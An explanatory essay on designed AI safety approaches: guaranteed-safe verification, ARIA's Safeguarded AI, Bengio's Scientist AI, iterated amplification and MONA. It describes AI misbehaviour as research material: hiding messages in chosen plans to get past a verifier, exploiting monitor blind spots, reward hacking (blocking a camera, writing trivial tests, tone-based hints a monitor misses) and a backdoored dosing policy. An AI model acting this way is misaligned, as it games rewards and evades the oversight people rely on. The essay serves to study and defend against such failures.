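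The verifier looks at the worst permitted demand, which exceeds planned generation by 0.7 GW. If one station fails, the shortfall is 1.7 GW, more than the reserve. The chance that at least one station fails is about one in 5,000, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI then proposes a reserve of 1.8 GW. Now only a double failure can cause a blackout, and its probability is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

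The verifier accepts this plan and issues a certificate. A year contains 17,520 half-hours, so if every plan is this good, the chance of a blackout in a year is below one in 5,000.

But perhaps both stations use the same transmission line, and storms cut it on average once in 100,000 half-hours. The chance of a blackout in a year is then about 16%. The arithmetic in the certificate is still right, but the model's assumption that the two stations fail independently is wrong.

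*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a simple way to allow for errors like this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $n = 17{,}520$, that is about 84%. But $\varepsilon$ has to come from outside the proof, and people who overlooked the shared line would probably have estimated it too low.

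The designers could instead drop the assumption that the failures are independent and have the model allow for any connection between them. A double failure might then be as likely as a single one, at one in 10,000, and the verifier would reject the 1.8 GW reserve. A reserve of 2.7 GW would pass, because it covers both failures at the highest demand. The guarantee would then hold during the storm, but the operator would have to pay for another 0.9 GW of reserve all year.

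### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and his co-authors grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
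| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Models proved to follow soundly from physical laws | Logic in which learned components represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI wrote and people audited part by part | Automated search that also uses internal states |
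| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proven upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. The grid example has a level 10 verifier, since its proof is a few lines of arithmetic, but its world model and specification would only be at level 3. The highest level for world models requires no model at all, because some properties can be verified without one. For example, a program can be designed never to send a command outside its permitted range, whatever happens in the world.

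Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand. For more complicated surroundings, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests having language models write it as probabilistic programs, which experts would then audit. This brings learning back into a sensitive part of the design. If the auditors miss a mistake in the world model, every certificate that relies on the faulty part is unreliable, whereas a missed mistake in a plan affects only that plan.

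### Can anyone model people?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the proofs would apply only to a heavily simplified model of the world. His example was the Perseverance lander. Its engineers verified the onboard software before it went to Mars, but they proved nothing about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have ruined the mission. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate.

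Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature turns out to be 20. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen, along with some things that can't. The range for electricity demand in the grid example works this way.

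This answers Dickson's further claim that a guarantee would require detailed and complete data about the starting state of the world. The grid's operator doesn't need to know which kettles are on, only that total demand is below 30.7 GW. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup if they diverge. The monitor would help with gradual errors, but it couldn't restore a transmission line that a storm had just cut.

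The answer is less convincing for biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should work only with a proof of safety, but Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a cruder test, which checks whether any protein a virus can make could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, since sound overapproximations usually reject some safe cases. It also wouldn't detect a toxin that harms people without entering their cells as a virus does, and Ammann concedes that the larger defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. A machine that provably won't make particular listed pathogens is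 much more realistic, because nobody has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

People are the hardest part to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible, and suggests letting the model include a range of possible behaviours for each person. Modelling people this way is easy when only totals matter. If 25 million households each have an independent 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment, the expected load is 500 megawatts, and the typical variation is only about 1 megawatt. But if an AI assistant tells all of them that electricity is cheapest at six o'clock, and 5% turn on their kettles at once, the load is 2,500 megawatts. A model based on how people behaved before the assistant existed would not predict this increase, which the assistant caused.

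A model of human behaviour has to allow for a much wider range of actions when an AI talks to individuals, because some people might do almost anything after a long conversation with a very persuasive system. A model that allows for all of these actions would be sound, but a verifier using it could approve hardly anything.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world is not too complex to model accurately enough, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. That seems right, but the AI's model might exist only in its parameters, where nobody can audit it. A verifier also has to bound the effects of every plan it approves, while an attacker has to find only one plan that works. For example, it could be much easier to predict that one lie will fool one person than to prove that no sentence in a long report will mislead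 anybody.

### The challenge about psychology

Ammann responded that the scheme is meant for AI that may no longer be safe to talk to directly because it could understand and exploit human psychology, but not for AI that could discover new physical principles just by thinking. A commenter on the response asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the answer was to use the AI only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions, the commenter asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks would cover.

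Ammann's defence against hidden messages limits how much information an AI can convey through its choice of solution. A dangerous AI could hide a message in a correct plan, perhaps in the last digits of the generating schedule. If 1,024 schedules are equally acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But if the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is unique, the AI can only give that solution or refuse, so it can communicate at most one bit. Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, designers could limit the number of bits instead.

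Another reader thought this limit could serve as the model of psychology. The model would assume that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than $N$ bits, so designers would only need to restrict how much an AI communicates and how often people use it. The same reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for $N$, and that an AI could also send information through its response time or energy use.

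Such a limit might work for a grid schedule or a mathematical proof. It excludes ordinary conversation, because a 300-word answer carries more than a thousand bits, at roughly one bit per letter of English. Nobody in the discussion estimated what share of valuable work could be done within the limit.

Ammann accepts much of this restriction. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood fields where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Generality would come from using the same method to build many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification.

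So the response answers the objection that every model is imperfect, but it avoids the objection about people by leaving out the tasks where people matter most. One critic in the comments was frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs them when arguing that guarantees are important. The complaint is fair, though a safe way to use a dangerous AI on the grid would be valuable even if the AI could never safely chat with people.

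### What the specification leaves out

The grid's specification limits the chance that demand exceeds supply. An AI could satisfy it by disconnecting a town whenever supply ran short, since that would reduce demand. The designers could add rules about disconnections and hospitals, but the AI searches for the cheapest permitted plan and will exploit any gap they leave. The King Midas problem therefore applies to safety rules as well as objectives.

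Ammann replies that the specification only has to mark out states the system must not enter, not describe everything people value. Designers can specify good performance separately. They can use AI to look for surprising plans that the current rules permit, so that people notice the missing rule before anyone carries out such a plan. Outsiders can also read a written specification and object to it.

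*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds the useful restriction that a specification must have a limit at which the AI has completely satisfied it. A planner told to minimise the chance of a blackout always has a reason to do more, but a planner told to keep that chance below one in a million has no such reason once it meets the target. This removes some of the pressure to find extreme plans, although the planner may still look for them to save money.

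These replies work well for a grid, where engineers have decades of experience with what can go wrong, but poorly for the paper's example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what an opaque network believes.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich goes further and doubts that anyone can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Ammann replies that she isn't claiming 100% safety, and points out that every other approach to AI safety also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. This doesn't really refute Dietterich's argument. It is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but "guaranteed" is a rather strong word for a result that depends on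 them.

### Are the proofs too costly?

Hatfield-Dodds also argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools. This objection mostly doesn't apply, because the scheme verifies outputs rather than the large model itself.

It still applies in part when the output is itself a neural network, such as a small controller for the grid. Here a good certificate can make the checking much cheaper. Suppose the grid's frequency should be 50 hertz, and $x_t$ is the deviation from it after $t$ seconds. The controller at least halves the deviation each second, while disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz:

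$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + 0.1$$

If the deviation is at most 0.2 hertz now, it will be at most $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$ hertz a second later. The same step applies to every later second, so the deviation never exceeds 0.2 hertz, and nobody has to simulate the future to show this. For a real controller, a person or an AI may need a long search to find a suitable boundary, but the verifier only has to check that the system never crosses it, by proving the inequality for every state inside. The 0.1 hertz limit on disturbances comes from the world model. If disturbances can actually reach 0.3 hertz, the deviation can approach 0.6 hertz.

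Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling and specification, which he considered the harder part. He thought that an AI able to do those well would already be dangerous. Ammann answered that today's kind of AI could assist experts with modelling much as it assists programmers, provided the experts could still audit the result.

Later events have partly supported both of them. AI now writes long formal proofs, and proofs have become much easier to produce. It is less clear that trustworthy models have become easier to produce too. Language models have written working models of board games from the rules, but a power grid's behaviour depends on weather, ageing equipment and millions of customers, and an auditor would have no rulebook to check the model against.

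Dickson also raised the practical problem of how a buyer can know that a proof belongs to the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie the certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. This meets the objection in principle, but it requires trusting the hardware too.

### What happened when the UK funded the idea

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for ambitious research, began a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs in the way Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed.

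The programme planned to fund a dedicated team to develop machine learning for this purpose, but cancelled the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations over the previous year. He now expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team.

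ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools. These include a common language for describing different kinds of system, a database that accepts a new statement only with a valid proof, and ways for people to inspect what fleets of AI agents produce. By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan published that month, Ammann compares the ambition with the invention of the relational database, which gave programmers a general way to store and query information.

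The revised plan also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will now concentrate on making society more resilient. A water company, for example, can install secure software whatever the developers of powerful AI decide, whereas a gatekeeper protects people only if those developers use one.

The programme turned first to cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attackers more capable. The field also had an encouraging precedent in HACMS, a project run about a decade earlier by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. Ammann notes that the effort of proving such software correct has scaled poorly with its size, a problem AI might now solve. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology than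 in other fields.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of a power grid, water system or air traffic network. Many of these connections once ran on their own wires but now use the internet. A firewall is far easier to verify than the grid itself, because engineers can state exactly which messages it should let through and don't have to predict the weather or how customers will behave.

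A verified firewall would make an attack by a dangerous AI harder, but it wouldn't control what that AI does elsewhere. The change of plan therefore shifted the programme's focus partly from guaranteeing the behaviour of powerful AI to protecting the things it might attack. Grid balancing remains on the list of later applications, along with medical devices and transport.

As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to award for applications, and the programme was due to run until the end of 2027. The successes cited in its plan, such as HACMS, came from earlier projects. ARIA's experience so far is better evidence about which problems the advocates consider manageable than about whether the full scheme works. The plan also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker can catch a bad proof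 from an untrustworthy model, but people also want AI to help write the specifications, and a subtle omission in a specification could pass every check.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, wants to replace the hand-audited world model with a learned predictor. He and his colleagues described this system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One use would be in a guardrail for an AI agent. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

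Its caution would come from considering many theories at once. If $D$ is the data seen so far and $T$ is a theory that might explain them, the probability that action $a$ causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose a gale is approaching and the agent proposes the grid plan with 1.8 GW in reserve. One theory is that the two large power stations fail independently. It has a probability of 99% given the data and implies a one-in-100-million chance of a blackout. The other theory is that both depend on one exposed line, and it implies a 50% chance of a blackout in this weather. It has a probability of only 1%, but the overall chance of a blackout is about

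$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.005$$

This is far above one in a million, so the guardrail blocks the plan. A system that used only the most probable theory would have approved it.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is impossible for realistic sets of theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Bengio's earlier version of the idea, in which a neural network learns to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. With a larger network and more training, its estimates should approach the right values. The paper places such a world model at level 2, or possibly level 4 if it passes further checks.

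The safety argument is weakest where it moves from saying that the trained network's estimates approach the right values to saying that they are already close enough. If the network gives the shared-line theory a probability of one in ten million when it should be 1%, its estimate for a blackout falls to about six in 100 million, and the guardrail approves the plan. The formula for combining theories is designed and anyone can analyse it, but the probabilities that go into it are learned. Scientist AI would also have to learn what counts as harm, at least where nobody can write a definition.

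The same gap affects the claim that Scientist AI would have no goals. Its training objective has a single best answer to each question, the correct probability, so a perfectly trained predictor could not choose its answers to influence people. A real network only approximates that predictor and may behave differently on questions unlike those in its training. The agent it monitors might also search for actions whose danger Scientist AI underestimates, much as the Go adversaries searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.

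Even a predictor without goals can become part of an agent. Hatfield-Dodds points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a user can ask a tool which action would be best, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. Keeping Scientist AI non-agentic therefore depends on both how its developers train it and who controls it.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not show that a trained predictor would give reliable estimates for the rare and unfamiliar actions where a guardrail matters most. Scientist AI could cover far more of what a general-purpose AI does than an audited world model could, because nobody would have to write the theories by hand. However, it would lack the proven bound that made the grid certificate useful.

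## Can amplification take the place of some learning?

Bengio's Scientist AI would learn to predict harm from data, and nobody could check most of its predictions. Iterated amplification also relies on learning, but its training signal comes from a trusted person helped by copies of the model.

Amplification is for tasks that nobody knows how to score. Suppose a city wants an AI to choose between two designs for a transit system. If the AI learns to imitate planners, it will share their mistakes, and a single planner may judge something so large poorly. If it learns from how transit systems turn out, each new data point takes about ten years. A quicker measure, such as passenger satisfaction after a month, can lead to reward hacking.

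*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) suggests a way around this. A person who can't judge a whole transit system may still be able to break the question into parts, and a model may be able to answer those parts even if it can't judge the whole system either.

### One round at a time

Each round of iterated amplification has four steps:

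1. A person receives a question, such as which design is better, and splits it into smaller ones, such as which design costs more to build and which serves more people.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers, deciding for example how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.
4. Developers train the model to give the person's final answer directly, without the intermediate questions. This step is distillation.

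The next round starts with the improved model. At first its answers are useless, so the person answers only what they can manage alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then build slightly harder answers out of them, which the model learns in turn. If $X_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds and $H$ is the person, the aim is

$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

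where $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ means the person working with copies of $X_n$. If every question splits into ten and each round of distillation is perfect, the model after one round matches a person working alone. After two rounds it matches a person with ten helpers, and after six rounds a team of 111,111 people.

AlphaZero's training is similar, because its network learns to imitate a search that uses the network. But AlphaZero also has the result of each game, which the rules of Go determine. Amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines answers. This removes the need to reward long-run outcomes that no one can judge, but it also means that training can't use outcomes to correct the person's mistakes.

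Distillation is still ordinary learning, and it can misgeneralise. Suppose doctors working with copies of a model choose the right infusion pump dose in every training case. The distilled controller could still be policy B, which gives a lethal dose when a rare trigger appears. Using the slower amplified system at the bedside would not entirely solve this, because the copies the doctors consult are also products of distillation. Amplification therefore mainly helps to get the training signal right. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model during training, and Christiano hoped that such an overseer would make verification and transparency easier.

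### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 applications of the rule. A model that can already work out six applications can work out thirteen by calling itself twice, starting the second time from the first answer, and then looking up one last step.

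The researchers used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. To call it less often, they trained a second network to imitate how it split questions and combined answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation.

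These results showed that training can be stable when a model learns from a target that depends on the model itself. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results didn't show that a person could split a question about transit, or that a network could learn to imitate how a person does it. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said they had explored the method only "in a preliminary way".

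### How errors add up

In the 2018 tasks, the model was slightly less accurate on questions that needed more levels of splitting, since a correct answer depended on several correct sub-answers. In a large problem this effect can be severe. If a thousand sub-answers each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Christiano proposed a remedy in 2016 called reliability amplification, in which several copies answer each question and then settle on one answer. In the simplest version they vote. If three copies each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

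$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%.

Voting has to remove more errors than splitting adds. Suppose a copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$, and a person combines ten answers, any one of which can spoil the result. The combined answer is wrong with probability about $10\varepsilon$. A vote among three such answers is wrong with probability about $3 \times (10\varepsilon)^2 = 300\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. One round of splitting and voting therefore lowers an error rate of 0.1% to about 0.03%, but raises an error rate of 1% to about 2.6%.

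A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that majority voting also raises the error rate on any question that the copies usually get wrong. If three copies each have an independent 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Open-ended questions are also difficult because they may have many good answers. Christiano imagined a copy that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can reduce the 1% failure rate. Long tasks are harder still. Three copies might have three different plans, so choosing one copy's first step commits the others to a plan they don't fully understand. Christiano wanted the copies to discuss their proposals and agree on a shared plan, but a harmful copy could take part in that discussion too. The method only works if the harmful copy is no more capable than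 the others, because a more capable one could persuade them to accept something subtly bad.

### A million correct steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides striking recent evidence for splitting and voting. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model made every one correctly.

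Each call to the model handled one move. The model received a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one of them was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of completing $s$ steps without a mistake is

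$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and no voting, a million correct steps in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of success to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

The votes had to be nearly independent for this to work. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these shared errors by throwing out very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from confused reasoning.

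The experiment tests reliability amplification much more than iterated amplification, because the researchers did not train the model on the combined result. They also supplied the strategy and divided it into steps. Every move had a single correct answer, so counting votes was easy. The result shows that a rather unreliable model can carry out a very long plan once someone has split it up well, but not that the model could have found the plan.

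### When the copies agree on the wrong answer

If three copies share a flaw that makes them wrong together 1% of the time, the majority is also wrong 1% of the time. Even a small overlap in errors can remove most of the benefit of voting. In the earlier example of a thousand sub-answers with a 0.1% error rate each, three independent votes on each sub-answer reduce the chance of at least one error from 63% to about 0.3%. If all three copies share one error in ten, the chance falls only to about 10%.

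Using different models doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they were related or if both were accurate. One pair of related models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The finding about accuracy is discouraging because designers would tend to choose the most accurate models for a vote.

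In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The vote did worse even though at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The model that combines the answers may have the same weakness. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer from a source whose errors resemble its own. In late rounds of amplification, a model might do most of the splitting and combining for the person, so it would be judging answers from copies inclined to make the same mistakes it does.

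Models seem to make different kinds of errors on Towers of Hanoi and on questions about Colombian law. A model that knows the Hanoi strategy makes occasional slips, which another attempt usually corrects, while a model with a false belief about the law will tend to repeat it. Voting is useful against slips, but an alignment failure that comes from training is more likely to resemble the false belief, since every copy of the model has the same parameters.

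### Making harmful inputs harder to find

Shared flaws are especially dangerous when somebody is looking for them. A person might handle ordinary questions well but make a terrible decision after reading one clever, manipulative message, and a model that imitates the person may inherit that weakness. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the task of making such inputs harder to find.

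His idea was to show each copy only a small piece of the input. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a computer could test all of the billion possible three-word messages, but not the $10^{900}$ possible 300-word messages. If a manipulative argument needs a few hundred words to work, a copy that never sees more than three words at a time is safe from it. Ammann's limit on the number of bits an AI may communicate is based on a similar intuition.

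The restriction severely limits what each copy can understand. A copy that sees three words of a contract can't tell whether the contract is fair, so that judgment has to come from combining thousands of tiny answers. An attacker might then write a contract whose pieces each look harmless but together lead the copies to a harmful conclusion. Testing every three-word message would not reveal this attack.

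### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Instead of imitating an overseer, a model could propose steps and learn from the overseer's scores, since it is often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a training method, building on Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that take actions an overseer would approve of.

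In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, which is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the credit for an action $a$ in situation $s$ is only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still follow long plans, but training reinforces a plan only if the overseer sees why each step is useful.

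One of the test environments is a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and scores 0.95. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes, perhaps in 15 steps, and score 1.85. Ordinary training therefore rewards blocking the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera immediately loses 0.01 points, gets no credit for the second box, and gives the overseer no reason to approve.

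*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the difference in data the original team had released for a neural-network version of the game. The ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to write test cases and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back. Both methods used the same ratings, so the improvement came from how training assigned credit for those ratings.

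In a third task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept it. The researchers set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted which decision would be rewarded. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor almost never objected. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

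The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden signals returned. An overseer who consults a more powerful predictor could have the same problem. If the overseer asks only whether an application will lead to a high reward, the predictor may detect the hidden signal and correctly predict that it will. An amplified overseer is such a predictor, so it would need to judge whether a step is a good idea, not whether it will score well.

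MONA has other limits. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test answers. It removes one reason that training produces multi-step cheating, but a model could still cheat for other reasons. It also discourages good plans that the overseer can't follow. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A cautious overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm it prevents is still limited.

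Learning the overseer adds another difficulty. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a trained one, the best agent still never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned the task. Because it so rarely behaved as intended, the fact that it never exploited the camera is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

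### Do good parts make a good whole?

In 2018, Yudkowsky objected to amplification partly because he doubted that a system inherits good intentions from its parts. Thousands of kind people could each follow a few rules for moving symbols around and together run a program that none of them understands. Their kindness couldn't influence what the program does, because none of them would know what their own step is for.

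He also doubted that enough small steps add up to great ability. He imagined a group of people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and have only one day each to work. He asked how they could ever invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by running a smarter program they did not understand, the safety of that program would be a new problem.

Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts can still do harm. He argued that harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that one can start with weak agents that don't contain them and combine the agents without adding any. He expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be split up, and wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their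 predictions differed.

Christiano's position is easier to defend because the splitting doesn't need to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies together do only slightly better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, without the internal politics of a human organization. However, some skills may not split at all. Yudkowsky's example was a person who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it. A written chain of questions and answers would leave out a strong player's intuition, much as a cognitive emulation might. If the chain contains the step "develop an intuition for Go", nobody can check that step by reading it.

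### Flaws in the learned parts

Yudkowsky's other main objection concerns distillation. He expected any network that learns to imitate people to match them on typical inputs but to have odd flaws on others. Ordinary use might never reveal these flaws, but a powerful search for good plans produces unusual inputs and is likely to run into them. Repeated amplification would then build each new model on a flawed one.

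It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending a radio signal. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this serious problem because it would have no hidden purposes that the person lacked. But Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone so exactly would take more ability than the person has, much as a program that plays exactly like a historical Go master is harder to build than one that beats him. If so, developers would need a dangerously capable AI before they could start.

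Christiano hoped for imitations that were less capable than people but failed in harmless ways, so he didn't rely on perfect imitation either. To catch hidden purposes, he wanted a smarter overseer that could see inside the weaker model, along with the techniques for worst-case performance. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

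The flaws that survived KataGo's adversarial training support Yudkowsky's prediction, but they were benign, so Christiano could still be right to hope for harmless failures. The two also disagreed about how much work each new generation of AI would require. Christiano saw more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI improved, without much new effort. He believed Yudkowsky put that chance below one in ten.

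### Nobody has a theory of the person

Taylor's objection in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* applies even if distillation works perfectly. She argued that proving amplification safe would require a mathematical model of a reasoner with limited time for which splitting tasks and combining the results works, and then a demonstration that people fit the model. She knew of no such model. The scheme was meant to align learning systems, but it depended on human deliberation, which she didn't regard as learning.

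She added that each step in Christiano's case was plausible, and that it is hard to do research on a claim when all you know is that it might be true. Christiano thought he could analyse the scheme without a full theory of human reasoning, using more general terms such as how strongly a process optimises for something. He was aiming for an argument from reasonable assumptions about people, with very good evidence for each, and didn't expect a formal proof.

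That evidence still gives little support to the most important assumption, that a person can coordinate copies of a model on a hard question without introducing harmful optimisation. The 2018 experiments replaced the person with an algorithm, and the Towers of Hanoi experiment replaced the person's judgement with a known strategy. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and wrote that it had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces".

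### Amplification compared with hand design

An amplified system is easier to inspect than an ordinary language model but harder to inspect than a hand-written program. For the transit question, it would leave a record of every sub-question and answer. A reviewer could notice that no sub-question covered maintenance, or that a copy's estimate of a tunnel's cost was wrong. The reviewer couldn't see why the estimate was wrong, because the copy is a neural network. In a hand-written route planner, someone can trace the cause of that kind of error too.

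Distillation then removes most of the advantage, because the trained model answers in one go and may reach its answer quite differently from the people and copies it learned from. Developers can keep the record by running the slow version for important decisions, though this takes many more calls to the model.

Amplification could handle a much wider range of problems than hand design. Nobody can write a formula for how much a quieter street is worth compared with a faster train, but a person can make that judgement when the question comes up, and the model can learn from it. A programmer would have to anticipate every such judgement or leave it out.

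Hand design is the better choice when somebody can write down the rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without any voting. Amplification is more attractive when nobody knows how to write such a program. But in those tasks, two good answers often look different, which makes it harder to count votes or to notice that all the copies have made the same mistake.

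## When is a designed system worth its costs?

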